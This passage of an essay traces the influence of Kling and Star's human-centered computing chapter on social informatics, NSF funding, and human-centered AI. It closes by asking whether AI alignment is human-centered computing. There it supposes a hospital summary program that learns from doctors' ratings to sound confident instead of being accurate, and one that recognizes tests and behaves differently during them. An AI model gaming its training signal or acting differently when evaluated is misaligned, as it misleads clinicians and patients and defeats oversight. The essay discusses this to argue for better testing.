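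The productivity recovery of the late 1990s weakens Attewell's more pessimistic claims. He expected the burden of learning new software to be permanent, yet productivity grew faster even as software kept changing. The narrower claim that the benefit of computers depends heavily on how firms use them still holds.

Kling's original argument depends only on this narrower claim, not on national productivity figures. A firm can raise its output per hour by making its clerks' jobs worse. In the studies of the 1970s and 1980s that Kling reviewed, clerks on average benefited less from computerization than professionals did, largely because they had less power at work. Productivity is therefore a rather poor test of whether a system is human-centered, though discussing it was a good way to get the attention of people who paid for computers.

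The same puzzle could recur with AI. If firms spent heavily on it and national output per hour barely changed, the reason could be that they had not yet reorganized around AI, but the gains could also be late, badly measured or small. A study like Brynjolfsson and Hitt's, comparing heavy users of AI that have reorganized with heavy users that have not, would test the organizational explanation better than any national figure.

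## The research they recommended and what later work did with it

Researchers would have to follow the same firms for years to find out whether reorganizing helps them benefit from computers. Kling and Star wanted similar patience in designing human-centered systems. Sanfilippo and Fichman (2014), in *The Evolution of Social Informatics Research (1984-2013)*, credit the chapter with a theory of such systems. Most of the theory they describe matches the chapter's four requirements, but they also make explicit that development should be long-term and iterative.

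They also credit the chapter with bringing externalities into social informatics. These are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction, such as an employer whose worker keeps leaving to deal with a parole tracker's false alarms. They trace another finding to the chapter, that people share unequally in the results of computerization.

This advice about method would take a lot of time and work to follow. A parole department can check a tracker's map in an afternoon, but to learn whether the tracker helps people finish parole, it would have to follow the wearers for years and compare them with parolees who had no tracker. To learn about externalities, it would also have to talk to employers and families, who don't have to answer.

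### Test beds and field studies

Lesk and Wiederhold's group wanted quicker results that other researchers could reuse. Lesk and colleagues complained that people judged far too many projects and commercial products "only by intuitive feeling". They wanted every project to include evaluation from the start, and they saw the solution to any one problem as a contribution to general principles about how people deal with information.

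The competitions they proposed suit this aim well. When every team searches the same documents, a difference in scores probably comes from the software. It is much harder to explain why a records system works in one hospital and fails in another, because no two hospitals are alike. But a competition isolates the software by holding constant the incentives, staffing and support that Kling thought determined whether a system worked. An agency could sensibly pay for both kinds of research. The group's request for help finding communities for experiments would have given field researchers a place to start.

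The group's plan for supporting creative work shows that a program of tool-building could overlook whether people would use the tools. Following Shneiderman, the group divided creative work into four steps: getting access to what a community already knows, making something new, consulting other people, and passing the results back to the community. It wanted better tools for every step. Lotus Notes had offered Price Waterhouse's consultants most of this support, but the junior consultants hardly used it.

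The group's views on training were closer to Kling's. It noted that interdisciplinary programs are hard to set up, and asked for money for faculty, staff and graduate students as well as equipment. Its model was the new School of Information at the University of Michigan.

### Kling's case for teaching organizational analysis

Kling had made his own case for training four years before the workshop. American computer science programs were then awarding well over 30,000 bachelor's degrees and almost 10,000 master's degrees a year. In its 1992 report *Computing the Future*, a National Research Council board had urged the discipline to take more interest in applications. Kling (1993), in *Organizational Analysis in Computer Science*, welcomed the report but thought it relied on a skill that few computer scientists had.

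Kling used computer modeling as his example. The report assumed that policy makers use models to make better decisions, and Kling asked what would happen if they used them to justify decisions they had already made. Congress and the White House budget office both produce economic forecasts, and the American system of checks and balances more or less guarantees that the two will disagree. A programmer who thinks of a forecast only as an aid to decisions will misunderstand what each side wants from its model, and the programmer's good intentions don't determine how anyone will use it.

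Kling also wanted computer scientists to broaden the theoretical foundations of their subject, which they usually took to be mathematics. They could describe text editing as a function that takes a text and a list of changes and returns a revised text. This description is correct, but it doesn't explain why many people prefer an editor that shows the page as it will print. Computer scientists had already accepted human-computer interaction as a core subject, so they had in effect admitted that some of their foundations lay in theories of human behavior. Kling wanted them to add theories of work and organization, because people also have to learn a system, manage the data it produces and coordinate with others who use it.

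A computer scientist could accept the psychology and still resist this last step. Kling's best support for it is a comparison between two ordinary office programs. Email was very popular, but people often ignored group calendars, even when both came in the same package. A group calendar is useful only if everyone keeps it up to date, which burdens people who may get little from it. A psychologist testing the calendar's screen with one person at a time would probably miss this.

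Business schools already taught something similar under the name "information systems", but Kling thought they concentrated on businesses, often in the service industries, and neglected hospitals, libraries, military operations, air traffic control and homes. He wanted computer science departments to study how designers turn people's preferences into requirements, how programming teams really work, and how computers change coordination and power within organizations. By his count, "some dozens of researchers" had built this field over 20 years. That left few potential teachers for a discipline producing some 40,000 graduates a year, and the shortage may have been the most serious practical obstacle to his plan.

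Kling's later writing on education was more ambitious. *Social Informatics Education in I-Schools* (Robbin, Hara and Day, 2005) collected his ideas from across his career. He wanted students to learn theories of how people and technology affect each other, and techniques for identifying a system's social consequences. They would also do case studies, local projects and internships. They would learn not to automatically adopt the goals of whoever commissions a system, which is close to the chapter's demand that designers state a system's purpose openly. A student who had learned this might ask the parole department what its tracker was for before starting to design it.

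Kling also wanted more fieldwork, in which researchers watch people at work, and he criticized surveys and experiments. His preference fits the study of Lotus Notes, where the explanation lay in the firm's billing rules, better than it fits the productivity debate, where some of the best evidence for his position came from a statistical comparison of firms.

### Social informatics as a research community

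The people around Kling did become a recognizable field. In November 1997 he held the workshop at Indiana that formally defined social informatics and produced a 210-page report. The sociologist Barry Wellman called the meeting "seminal" and said it helped the field find its proper label. Anderson and Courtright discussed his recollection on a mailing list after Kling's death. The NSF also funded some work in the area.

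But Sanfilippo and Fichman write that social informatics had a limited impact on policy makers, information professionals and educators in the 1990s because its research "was not yet very visible". They find that the field was most coherent between 2000 and 2005, when Kling's influence was strongest. Even then there were disagreements, and they name Agre, who co-wrote the chapter, as someone who questioned established findings early on. After 2005 the field diversified, and by 2014 they were asking whether it would expand or die out.

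Social informatics has survived on a modest scale. The Association for Information Science and Technology (ASIS&T) has a special interest group for it, whose 2017 symposium led to a journal issue, *The Social Informatics of Knowledge*. ASIS&T's *About Social Informatics* recommends Kling's 1999 article, which explains the field's name, as an introduction.

Gasson also thought that researchers had neglected these ideas. She wrote in 2003 that two principles looked well established in the information systems literature but seemed to have had little effect on research or practice: that designers should understand the whole "web" of activity around a computer, and that an organization's purposes change during design. Few papers, in her view, questioned the assumption that a human-centered system is simply a usable one. Her complaint was about a body of work going back to the early 1980s rather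 than the chapter specifically.

Robbin and colleagues report that Kling also thought people undervalued his concepts, and they cite the chapter as one of the places where this view appears. An author's sense of being ignored is weak evidence by itself, but here it agrees with what Gasson and the field's own historians found. Robbin and colleagues also tried to measure how far information schools had adopted his program, but found this "nearly impossible" and had only limited findings. Nobody could therefore say with much confidence whether the teaching had failed to spread or had spread under other names.

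### The NSF's human-centered computing cluster

In 2006 the US National Science Foundation merged its funding programs in Human-Computer Interaction, Universal Access, and Digital Society and Technologies into a single cluster called Human-Centered Computing. It planned two day-and-a-half workshops for that September to explain the cluster to researchers and hear which subjects they thought most important. Proposals were due between October and December.

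The cluster covered much of what both 1997 groups had wanted. The NSF described the field as having three dimensions: human, computer and environment. The human dimension ran from individuals through teams to society. Most of the topics would have pleased Lesk and Wiederhold's group, including interfaces that combine speech, text and gesture, software that adapts to its user, and systems for disaster response. Kling could have proposed one of the topics himself, the study of how government agencies and corporations respond to new information technologies and shape their introduction.

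There is little evidence that the NSF created the cluster because of the chapter's advice. In the abstract of its grant for one of the September workshops, the NSF mentions neither the 1997 workshop nor the chapter, and it presents the cluster as a merger of "longstanding programs". The NSF already funded research on interfaces, accessibility and society, so it could have decided to combine these areas without reading Kling and Star.

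There is better evidence of a personal connection. Suzanne Iacono, who worked at the NSF, had been Kling's student and wrote several papers with him in the 1980s on computers in organizations. Dutton (2009), in *Science of Socio-Technical Systems*, credits her with inspiring a series of research meetings, including a five-day summer institute in the Adirondacks in June 2009. One of the institute's two organizers came from Michigan's School of Information, the program that Lesk and colleagues had presented as a model. Kling's influence therefore reached the NSF through a former student, which makes it plausible that his ideas affected what the agency funded, but it doesn't connect the 2006 cluster to this chapter.

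### Use of the chapter in machine learning

The clearest link between the chapter and later work on AI is Chancellor's 2022 article on human-centered machine learning, which quotes the chapter's demand that designers consider organizations, teams and communities. Chancellor then proposes five practices for researchers:

- make sure that machine learning is a suitable response to the problem
- treat the statement of a problem as taking a position
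- define the people involved more widely than those who interact with the system
- give proper credit to contributions from the field in which the system will operate
- anticipate failures that arise from people and technology together

Suppose a team wants to predict which parolees will miss appointments. This framing assumes that the parolees are what needs predicting. A researcher who knew the area might point out that the office closes at 5:00 and the last bus arrives at 5:10. If so, the department should change its opening hours, which doesn't require machine learning.

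Several of the practices resemble Kling and Star's requirements. A wider definition of the people involved is close to their idea of a stakeholder, and a team that admits its problem statement reflects a position has partly stated the system's purpose. The quotation shows that the chapter was one of Chancellor's sources, but the practices may have come from elsewhere, since Chancellor also drew on Gasson and on research in human-computer interaction. Chancellor's option of not building the system at all has no counterpart in the chapter's four requirements.

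### Other routes to human-centered AI

"Human-centered AI" usually means AI that puts human needs and values first and adds to people's abilities instead of replacing them. Part of this idea can be traced to the other group at the 1997 workshop. In *Human-Centered AI*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Ben Shneiderman recalls several public debates in early 1997 with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. Maes wanted software agents that could take the initiative based on information about their users' interests, while Shneiderman wanted users to understand and control their software.

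Shneiderman was a major contributor to Lesk and Wiederhold's group. In his later essay, he tells computer scientists to build devices that "enhance and empower" people, which echoes the group's position on machines as tools. This position is narrower than Kling and Star's. If a parole officer could understand and control every function of a tracker, for example, it would satisfy Shneiderman's test for the officer but do nothing for the parolee.

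Researchers have recently returned to the question of who counts, though not necessarily because of Kling and Star. Ajmani and colleagues, for example, came to the puzzle of the prison owner in 2026 through value-sensitive design. Anyone who asks whom a system affects will soon run into the same difficulty, so the resemblance is poor evidence of influence. But it does suggest that Kling and Star identified a real problem, since researchers who started from a different approach still find it unsolved.

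### Is AI alignment a kind of human-centered computing?

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, or according to their values. In *HCC Is All You Need*, Eric Gilbert (2024) argues that alignment, or at least "the sensible kind", is just human-centered computing. If so, researchers who regard alignment as a new problem are overlooking decades of relevant work.

This has considerable merit. Suppose a hospital wants an AI program to write discharge summaries. Somebody has to decide whether the summaries should serve the patient, the family doctor or the insurer, then find out what these people need, build the program, and check with them that it helps. Researchers in human-centered computing have done this kind of work for years. An engineer who aligned the program with "human values" without asking whose values they were would repeat a mistake that others have already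 made.

The main difficulty is that a program can learn to pursue something other than what its makers intended, even when they understood their users perfectly. Suppose the hospital trains the program on doctors' ratings of its summaries. The doctors want accuracy and say so, but they are busy, and they give a confident summary with a subtle mistake the same high rating as a confident, correct one. The program might learn to be accurate or to sound certain. If both produce equally good ratings during training, no one can tell from the ratings which it has learned.

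Interviewing the doctors won't show it either, because it was already clear what they wanted. The hospital would need to test the program on cases where an accurate answer would differ from a confident one, such as a patient whose records contradict each other. It might also need researchers who can examine the program's internal workings. A program capable enough to recognize a test and behave differently during it would be even harder to check, and knowing its users better would not remove that difficulty.

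Gilbert's position can account for some of this. Watching doctors at work could reveal that they rate summaries in thirty seconds at the end of a shift, which would explain why they rate confident ones more highly. Human-centered computing also includes evaluation, and only people who know the ward can say which mistakes are dangerous. A defender could add that "sensible" was meant to exclude the more speculative worries about what AI systems want.

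That last defense would make Gilbert's claim true by definition, because it excludes from "sensible" alignment every problem that a study of people can't solve. The claim would then be no help to the hospital in testing its discharge program. That program isn't a speculative case, and a hospital would be foolish to ignore the possibility that the program had learned the wrong thing. A more useful claim is that human-centered computing covers a large part of alignment, including the choice of whose interests the program should serve. The hospital needs to make that choice before it can test the program, and it will still need people who know how to do the testing.
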